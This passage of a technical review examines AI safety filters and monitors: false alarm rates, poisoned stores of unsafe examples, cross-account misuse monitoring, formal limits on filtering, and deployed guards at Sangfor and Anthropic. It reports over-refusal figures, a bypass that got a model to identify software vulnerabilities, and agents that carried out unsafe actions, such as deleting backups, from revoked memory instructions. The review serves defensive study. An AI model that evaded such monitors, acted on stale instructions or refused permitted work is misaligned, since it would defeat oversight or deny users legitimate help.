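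| Harmless prompts | Number | Lowest of six models | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 1.0% | 11.8% | 28.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 750 | 0.0% | 5.2% | 12.1% |
| Medical | 1,000 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| Legal | 1,063 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 6.3% |

The filter's false positive rate depended heavily on the protected model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the filter flagged at most 3.9% of the prompts in any set, but with a Mistral model it flagged more than 10% in each of three sets. The filter represents each prompt by the protected model's token probabilities, so an operator who changes the model has to measure false positives again. The figures exclude refusals by the protected model itself, which would add to the refusals users see.

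Trained guards also wrongly flag harmless prompts, at very different rates. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which tests whether alarming words alone trigger a filter, and 9.05% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards on the prompts, reasoning and final answers of models that reason before answering. At all three stages, Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models flagged safe text at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe text. In the earlier test with many kinds of jailbreaks, the Llama Guard models instead missed most of the harmful prompts. Whether a guard seems too strict or too lenient can therefore depend on the benchmark.

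*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which a constitutional classifier, the type of filter Anthropic uses, blocked harmless academic content about biology. The researchers found such cases by giving several models the same questions and examining those on which the models disagreed. Operators could look for false alarms in a similar way, by reviewing responses that one guard blocks and another allows.

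Paired safe examples do help, at least on prompts. Learning from pairs removed most of Membrane's extra refusals of harmless chat prompts, and Choi and colleagues found a similar effect on agent tasks. When they removed only this step, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 6.3% to 26.2%, and the share of harmful tasks that got through rose slightly, from 25.9% to 28.3%. The pairs therefore made the filter more accurate, not just more lenient.

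SafeHarbor, by Liu and colleagues, creates its exceptions by giving a language model a group of harmful requests and a group of harmless ones. The model writes a rule that prohibits the harmful requests and an exemption for the harmless ones. In one case, an agent received a harmless request that mentioned backups and SSH, a tool for logging in to another computer. Those words also appear in requests to steal data, but the filter found an exemption for "making a backup copy" and allowed the request.

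*Poly-Guard* (2025) generates safe test examples by keeping the subject of an unsafe example and reversing its intent so that it follows the policy. An operator could similarly generate a safe version of a stored unsafe response, then check that the filter blocks the original and releases the safe version. Someone would still need to confirm that the rewritten response is safe.

### Errors in the store

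A wrong entry in the store can keep causing mistakes until someone removes it. Automatic labelling produces many wrong entries, particularly when a guard model judges text unlike its training data. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) used Llama Guard 2 to look for unsafe documents and found that it often flagged safe ones. The paper then also required a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to agree, but still needed manual review of the flagged documents to correct false positives.

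This is a good argument for having a person confirm each entry. People can't review all of a chatbot's traffic, but a store is small enough to check. At two minutes each, 1,000 entries would take about 33 hours. Even if two models had already agreed on every entry and 97% were correct, as in Yang's test on agent actions, the reviewer would find about 30 errors.

Duplicate entries in the store make a labelling error worse. Suppose a filter scores a response by the share of its five nearest stored examples that are labelled unsafe. If one of the five is a harmless text wrongly labelled unsafe and the other four are labelled safe, the score is 0.2. If the store contains three copies of the mislabelled text, the score rises to 0.6, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 blocks the response.

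*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with a store of AI agents' transcripts. During two months of testing, ambiguous entries stayed in the store too long and caused many false positives. The team changed the system to remove duplicates, rank the remaining entries by how suspicious they were, and show only the top ones to the model that made the decision. They identified duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the text, which normally match only for exact copies.

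Attackers may also plant entries in the store. Choi and colleagues tested this on Membrane with one attacker who could influence the store only through the normal learning process and another who could write entries directly into it. The table shows results at a 20% poisoning rate, the higher of the two tested. The middle column is for entries that labelled safe prompts unsafe, and the last column is for entries that labelled unsafe prompts safe.

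| How the false entries got in | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got through |
|---|---|---|
| No false entries | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Through the learning process | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Written directly into the store | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Written directly, with low weight for unreviewed entries | 10.8% | 2.1% |

The false entries mainly caused refusals, much as reversed labels did in Class-RAG. Few harmful prompts got through, because Membrane's guard uses retrieved entries as advisory input and still classifies the prompt itself. A store that blocks by similarity alone has no such check, so a harmless text labelled unsafe would cause it to block similar texts.

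The last row shows the effect of trusting reviewed entries more. Membrane ranks entries by similarity multiplied by a weight, which was 0.1 for unvetted entries. A planted entry with similarity 0.9 therefore scores 0.09 and ranks below a vetted entry with similarity 0.5 and weight 1. In the test, the search never returned a planted entry. But it would rarely return a genuine new entry either, so the filter would learn little from a failure until someone had reviewed it. Choi and colleagues did not test attackers who also knew the guard's instructions.

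### Old policies and private text

Stored entries can become outdated when an operator's policy changes. If a pharmacy removes controlled substances from its guard's list of forbidden subjects, the store of past unsafe responses may still block answers about them. Operators can avoid this by recording the policy version and harm category with each entry, then using those records to find and recheck the affected entries after a policy change.

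Marking an entry as withdrawn may not be enough if a language model still reads it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested AI agents whose memory contained revoked instructions. When no rule in the prompt opposed the unsafe action, the agents took it in 81.0% of trials. With an explicit prohibition, they still took it in 12.9%, although one scenario about deleting backups accounted for 83 of the 116 failures. Without that scenario, the rate was 4.6%. The study tested agents choosing actions rather than guards judging responses, but a store of past unsafe responses would also be safer if the software removed withdrawn entries from the search instead of relying on the model to ignore them.

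Stores also raise a privacy problem. An unsafe response may repeat a user's name, medical history or account of abuse, and the operator may copy it from a chat log into an index that lasts much longer than the log. She et al. cite earlier research in which retrieval systems leaked the contents of private databases. The risk is greater if the filter puts stored text in a guard's prompt and shows users the guard's explanation instead of a standard refusal, which would reveal much less.

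A model trained for the purpose can often reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding, so deleting the text but keeping the embedding does not make an entry anonymous. Operators therefore need deletion rules that cover the original text, the embedding, any generated variants and backups. One reasonable rule is to delete each entry on a set expiry date unless a reviewer finds it still useful. Operators also need to record which conversation each entry came from, so that they can find it when a user asks to have their data deleted.

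Storing a general description of the failure, as Membrane does, can reduce how much private text the store holds. The reviewer can also remove names and other personal details when confirming the entry. But the reviewer still has to read the original, so human confirmation exposes any personal details in it to the reviewer.

### Harm that a single response does not show

A filter that examines only a single response cannot determine what the user will do with it. A nurse asking about overdose thresholds and someone planning a poisoning could receive the same answer, so no label on the stored answer is right for both. If one in 1,000 people who ask the question intends harm, blocking the answer also denies it to the other 999. To tell these users apart, the operator needs other information, such as whether the account belongs to a hospital.

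Harm can also depend on a combination of answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, where one message is enough to carry out a harmful intent, from messages that are harmful only in context. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) makes a similar point about privacy. Each step in a chain can be legal by itself, so a reviewer who checked any single step would find nothing wrong, yet together the steps can move personal information from the setting where someone shared it to one where it hurts them.

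Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this kind of harm by how much a person learns about a forbidden answer. If the person gives the answer a probability of p₀ before using the model and p₁ afterwards, the leak is

leak = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.25. After one harmless-looking reply it rises to 0.5, a leak of 0.5 × log(2) = 0.35, using natural logarithms. After several more it reaches 0.9, and the total leak is 0.9 × log(3.6) = 1.15. An output filter's policy might have allowed every reply.

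To guarantee safety, the operator would have to limit the expected leak over all the replies a person can collect. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each reply leaks at most ε, then k replies leak at most k × ε plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. That term is zero under certain conditions, such as when the model's replies are deterministic given the forbidden answer.

They also describe a filter that can meet such a limit. It returns the model's real reply with probability t and an empty reply otherwise:

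t = ε / (largest expected leak from any single reply), up to a maximum of 1

If the operator allows a total leak of 0.5 over 50 replies, the limit per reply, ε, is 0.5 / 50 = 0.01. If the worst single reply could leak 0.2, the share of real replies the filter returns, t, is 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05, or one in 20. The model would be only 5% as useful wherever the operator applied the filter.

A more general theorem limits how useful any filter with this guarantee can be. Usefulness falls most when honest users want knowledge close to what the operator wants to protect, though the model can remain useful for other subjects. In practice, no operator could calculate the largest possible leak, because the calculation would have to account for every question and every attacker's prior beliefs. The proof also assumes that the filter cannot see a person's earlier conversations, but an operator can give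 it access to them.

### Looking across conversations

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that uses a store to connect related activity across accounts. Its inputs are transcripts of AI agents, including users' requests, not just chatbot responses. An ordinary monitor first gives each new transcript a suspicion score. The system then embeds the transcript and assigns it to a cluster of similar ones. If a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious transcripts, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

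The team hid attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as detected if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. With ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful, the new monitor detected 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.35% to 3.09%, while the ordinary monitor detected 75.0% with a false positive rate of 2.72%. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the new monitor detected 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both with a false positive rate of 1.47%.

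The monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, because it rarely called the second language model. But its false positive rate of 1.47% is still high. In a test with 27,200 harmless conversations, it would interrupt about 400. Real traffic would probably contain a much smaller share of attacks, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

The system also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who attempt them often reuse similar prompts from several accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across conversations. But it has to store suspicious transcripts that nobody has confirmed as harmful, and the longer it keeps them, the more private text it holds.

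Early flags can make such a monitor look better than it is, because a monitor that refused everyone's first message would stop every attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore counts a flag as correct only if it comes after enough evidence has appeared and before the harmful act.

### Formal limits on filtering

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that filters alone cannot make some language models safe. Most of the proofs rely on cryptography, including time-lock puzzles, which are messages that nobody can open without a set amount of computation.

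| Filter | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter that runs much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the model is one constructed for the proof | The filter cannot tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones |
| Prompt filter that can run longer than the model | The model and the attacker cooperate through a secret or public key | The filter still cannot tell them apart |
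| Output filter, even one that runs longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter cannot consult the true measure of harm | For some models and measures of harm, the filter cannot tell harmful outputs from safe ones |
| Filter that rewrites prompts | A hidden watermark in the text can survive the rewriting | Some harmful prompts still work |

In the first result, the model has enough computing time to find a meaning, but the filter does not. In the result for output filters, the filter can have more computing time than the model. Filtering is still difficult because the measure of harm depends on something in the output that no efficient program could find. This limit also applies to a store of past unsafe responses, since an efficient program can embed a response and search for its neighbours.

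These theorems show that such models exist, not that today's chatbots behave like them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived, and that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise from the output. Many harmful answers, such as phishing emails, are easy to recognise because they have to be plain to be useful. The theorem is more relevant to outputs whose effects are hard to predict. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customers.

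The theorems in the table rule out a guarantee that covers all models and all kinds of harm. They do not predict how many ordinary failures a filter will catch, and a filter could stop 99% of the harmful responses it meets without contradicting any of them.

The proofs about prompt filters assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals while the model is running. Anthropic's probe has this access, although that does not prove the probe is safe. An operator could also use a filter as capable as the model it checks, but that would be expensive, and the operator would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

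Ball and colleagues argue that sometimes the only way to judge how harmful an action is may be to carry it out. An operator can still limit the damage, for example by trying a proposed business plan on a small scale and having a person review the results before expanding it.

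## Observations from deployed filters

Stress tests show how a filter can fail, but not how often it fails in a working product. A few developers have published figures from filters on live services, with the fullest accounts coming from Anthropic and Sangfor, a security company based in Shenzhen. Both update their filters by retraining a guard model, and neither describes blocking responses for resembling stored unsafe ones.

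### How SESG turns a failure into a new guard

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update the 1.7-billion-parameter guard in its commercial product. The guard checks either a user's request alone or the request together with the response. The published scores do not separate the two, and most of the examples in the paper are user requests, so the results are weaker evidence about output filters than about prompt filters.

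A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a failure, such as a new jailbreak technique or a kind of harm that the guard never learned to recognise. The staff write a short description and attach at least 30 examples. The developers keep this human step partly because it makes the process hard to poison.

Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half safe. For a new jailbreak technique, a model works out how the technique changes a request and makes the same changes to requests drawn from a labelled pool of more than 100,000. Some of those requests are harmless, so the guard learns that an unusual form alone does not make a request unsafe. For a new kind of harm, every safe example covers the same subject as the harmful ones, so the safe examples on gambling include texts that discourage it.

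SESG next selects the examples that are hard for the current guard. The guard classifies each example eight times, and an example counts as hard if the guard is wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones. It adds at most half as many easy examples as there are hard ones for the class (harmful or safe) that the guard handles better, and at most a quarter as many for the other class.

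Suppose the guard misses most of a new threat, so 1,400 of 2,000 harmful examples are hard, compared with 600 of 2,000 safe ones. SESG keeps 1,400 + 350 = 1,750 harmful examples and 600 + 300 = 900 safe ones, for a total of 2,650.

This selection reduces the training data needed more than it improves accuracy. For gambling, the guard reached an F1 of 98.6 (on a scale from 0 to 100) with 2,740 selected examples and 97.3 with all 4,000. For a role-play jailbreak, the two scores were almost identical. Leaving out the easy examples entirely lowered the gambling score to 90.1. The paper also reports a drop to 89.4 for role play, but this is probably a misprint, because the detection and false positive rates beside it imply about 93.6.

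Each round trains a fresh copy of the base model on the examples kept from all rounds so far. Sangfor releases the new guard if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has not dropped by more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates more data, and after a second failure the staff take over. Results in between lead to an extra stage of reinforcement learning that penalises misses more than false alarms.

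The 5-point rule compares each guard only with the version before it, so three consecutive 4-point drops would all pass, even though the guard would have lost 12 points in total. No such decline occurred in the six rounds the paper reports.

### An index that finds unfamiliar traffic

SESG also searches an index of embeddings, but uses it to find kinds of harm that nobody at Sangfor has thought of yet, not to block anything. The index holds the guard's training data, and SESG looks for conversations far from all of it, whereas a filter that uses a store of past failures looks for texts close to its entries.

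The software embeds each conversation and finds the ten nearest training examples. Its novelty score is their average cosine distance:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(x, x′)), summed over the ten nearest training examples x′

A conversation scores 0.1 if its average similarity to its ten nearest examples is 0.9, and 0.4 if the average is 0.6.

The developers score every training example against the rest of the training data and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores. They recalculate the threshold after every update so that a kind of harm no longer counts as unfamiliar once the guard has learned it.

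Even if live traffic looked like the training data, about 1% of conversations would exceed this threshold. In a service with 100,000 conversations a day, that is 1,000, far too many to read. The software therefore clusters the unfamiliar conversations and sends the staff only clusters of at least 30. The staff decide whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise.

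The 30-member rule keeps the work manageable, but it also means this method can't detect a harm that occurs only a few times, however serious.

The paper doesn't say how many of the new threats the index found. It says that gaps of this kind are discovered mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed the guard allowing requests for help with gambling. The index may therefore have contributed little to the results.

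### What SESG achieved

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor identified 15 new threats that its guard had to learn, and SESG closed 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples handle poorly. With only 15 cases, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to nearly 100%.

A round took about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training stage, and needed about two hours of staff time. Updating the guard by hand had taken 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the staff could handle three or four threats a month. The developers put SESG's time at roughly a fifth of the manual time, but the ratio could be anywhere from 18% (16 hours against 90) to 60% (24 against 40). These hours exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat, which may be much longer.

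The paper gives detailed results for six of the threats. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Threat | Test cases, harmful / safe | Llama Guard 3 | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor's guard before | Sangfor's guard after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic language (jailbreak) | 1,039 / 898 | 59.49 | 93.59 | 72.68 | 96.24 |
| False claims about territory | 2,034 / 1,795 | 0.88 | 18.80 | 21.56 | 99.12 |
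| Dangerous safety advice | 128 / 56 | 66.67 | 70.05 | 60.96 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 357 / 399 | 28.78 | 86.35 | 52.42 | 98.20 |
| Role play (jailbreak) | 1,260 / 643 | 68.31 | 94.49 | 84.13 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical notation (jailbreak) | 413 / 497 | 52.21 | 92.52 | 57.95 | 97.00 |

In the gambling round, detection rose from 42.6% to 98.9% while the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, so the guard did not improve by simply flagging more of everything. In role play, the original guard's problem was that it flagged too many safe cases. Its false positive rate there fell from 66.9% to 1.7% after training.

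The guard also kept its general ability. Its average F1 on six public benchmarks was 85.3 before the six rounds and 86.8 after. One likely reason is that its training set includes plenty of other material, unlike those of the guards that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned. The original guard's data had about 200,000 records, and SESG adds safe examples on each new subject.

### How far to trust the SESG results

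The largest gap in the table partly reflects local policy. The territory category covers false statements about which country a place belongs to, and one test case is a question about hot pot that assumes Chongqing is in South Korea. Sangfor's list of harms follows the content rules where the company operates, and includes subversion of state power and damage to the nation's reputation. Llama Guard 3 has no such categories, so letting these texts through is correct under Meta's policy. A guard would get the same score of 0.88 by flagging about nine of the 2,034 harmful cases and none of the safe ones.

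The developers ran every guard with its official instructions. Adding a category for territorial claims to Llama Guard's prompt would have been a better test of the model's ability.

AdaptiveGuard scored 18.80 for a different reason. The territorial claims look like ordinary text, so its detector never flagged them and it received no training on them. The same happened with dangerous safety advice. These two results support having people report failures, but they do not show that SESG learns better from the same data. The other four threats are a better test of that, because the developers gave AdaptiveGuard all the examples that SESG had generated for them. AdaptiveGuard finished about 3 to 12 points behind SESG on those threats.

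Two of the paper's eight authors work at Sangfor, and the lead author did the work during an internship there. The main test sets come from Sangfor's traffic. The paper describes them as harmful cases the guard let through and safe cases it wrongly flagged, plus some safe cases that staff added. Testing a guard on its own past mistakes makes it look worse than it is and exaggerates any later improvement. But the description can't be complete, because the original guard detected 97.4% of the harmful role-play cases.

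The developers checked the final guard on three sets of jailbreaks from published research, where it had F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms were impossible and precision was automatically 100%. The scores correspond to detection rates of about 89%, 94% and 86%. These are still good results for attacks from outside the company, although AdaptiveGuard did slightly better on the second set. Sangfor has released all nine test sets, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

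The main comparison includes no guard with a memory of past attacks. SESG's developers argue that such guards can store an attack only after encountering it, and that they generalise weakly to variants. Membrane's results partly support this, since its entries helped less against attacks it had not learned. But SESG also has to encounter a threat first, and it needs at least 30 examples, more than Membrane needed to improve considerably. A direct test of SESG and Membrane on Sangfor's threats would have been more useful than the argument.

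### Refusals and costs at Anthropic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on examples that language models generate from a written set of rules. The versions described in Anthropic's two papers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their refusal rates on live traffic are much lower than should be expected from a filter that covers every category in Llama Guard's list.

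Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested the first version of their classifiers on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. According to Anthropic, the increase was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

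Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for the successor, all checking both prompts and responses. The first row of the table shows their rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
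| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, and the second is the share of all queries flagged over a month. The table also suggests that the new design accounts for little of the drop, because the old design refused only 0.073% of live traffic after Anthropic rebuilt it. The final design refused slightly more than the two before it, and its main advantage is that it needs less compute.

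Some of the savings came from ordinary engineering. Even without the lightweight first check, a newer, better optimised version of the large classifier used a third as much compute as the old one. The final design has 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead, or 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate that it adds about 1% to the compute needed to serve a model. That estimate is for Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage for a small one.

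The failure rates are less certain than the costs. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final design. With only one failure, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is above the measured rate of every other design. Nobody found a universal jailbreak (one method that gets detailed answers to all the test questions) for the final design. Expert testers outside the paid programme found some for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

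Cunningham and colleagues report that some failures during development and testing came from the surrounding software rather than the classifiers, because bugs in it created effective jailbreaks. An operator therefore has to test the complete path from request to response, since an accurate guard doesn't help if the software skips it or misreads its classification.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in OpenAI's 2025 filters. A fast classifier first decides whether a text is about a high-risk subject such as biology, and a check that uses more compute then runs on the texts that are. Their description doesn't include refusal rates or compute costs.

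### Updates after failures and false alarms

The filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the user gets an answer from an older, less capable Claude model rather than a refusal. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

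The 5% figure is hard to compare with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges. If a typical session had 20 exchanges, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% per exchange, about five times the earlier rate. Anthropic does not publish the number of exchanges per session.

Many of these flags were intentional. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch and added what it calls a safety margin, in which the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. It later said that it blocks a large fraction of low-risk cybersecurity requests for the same reason. A high false alarm rate on such a filter is partly a policy decision, so better training alone would not remove it.

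The first major update followed a reported failure. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers could get it to identify software vulnerabilities despite the filters. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic suspended the model for all users and trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It gives no figure for that increase and does not describe how well the classifier handles variants of the technique. Anthropic argues that the failure was minor because several weaker models could produce the same results.

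The second update, unlike the first, loosened the filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Because the rules and the classifier changed together, the figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive policy. Anthropic says that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no detection rate.

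Filters on later models use more information. Claude Opus 5 has a probe that checks every request and a second model that judges what the probe flags, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The checks also cover files, search results and other material the model reads, any of which can trigger a switch to an older model. Anthropic says it also considers signs of how trustworthy an account is, which may help distinguish between users who ask the same question for different reasons.

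### What live traffic cannot show

The detection rate of a deployed filter can't be calculated from its flags alone, because they don't include the harmful exchanges it missed. Suppose a filter flags 500 of a million exchanges, and reviewers confirm that 50 of the 500 are harmful. The record of flags would be the same whether the filter missed another 50 harmful exchanges, for a detection rate of 50%, or another 4,950, for a detection rate of 1%.

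Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of queries that the filter flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it measures neither precision nor detection rate. Because the filter ran silently, the figure also leaves out the rephrased queries that some users would have sent after seeing a refusal.

Reviewers would have to read a large random sample of released responses to estimate how many unsafe ones the filter misses. If they read 3,000 and found nothing unsafe, the filter could plausibly still be missing 1,000 unsafe responses in a million, twice as many as it flags in the example.

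Sangfor's record of 14 threats out of 15 counts only the threats that someone noticed. Its index can find some that customers and staff overlook, but only if the text is unlike the training data. A harmful conversation that closely resembles safe training examples gets a low novelty score, so the index misses it, as does the guard. The paper gives no false positive rate for ordinary live traffic or estimate of how many harmful conversations got through before each update.

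An update can also create failures that nobody is testing for. In SESG's fifth round, the extra training stage raised the guard's score on all five threats it had learned, but its score on the mathematical jailbreak, which it had not yet learned, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. The release test could not have caught this drop because it covers only known threats.

Complaints are a better guide to false alarms than to misses. Anthropic says that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. Programmes that pay people to report misses do not find them all. Outside researchers found the Fable 5 bypass after teams had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards.

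Finding past failures also requires records of past traffic. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to look for new jailbreaks and false alarms, and then deletes almost all of it. Deletion protects users' privacy, but if a new attack is discovered three months into deployment, investigators usually cannot check whether anyone used it in the first two months.
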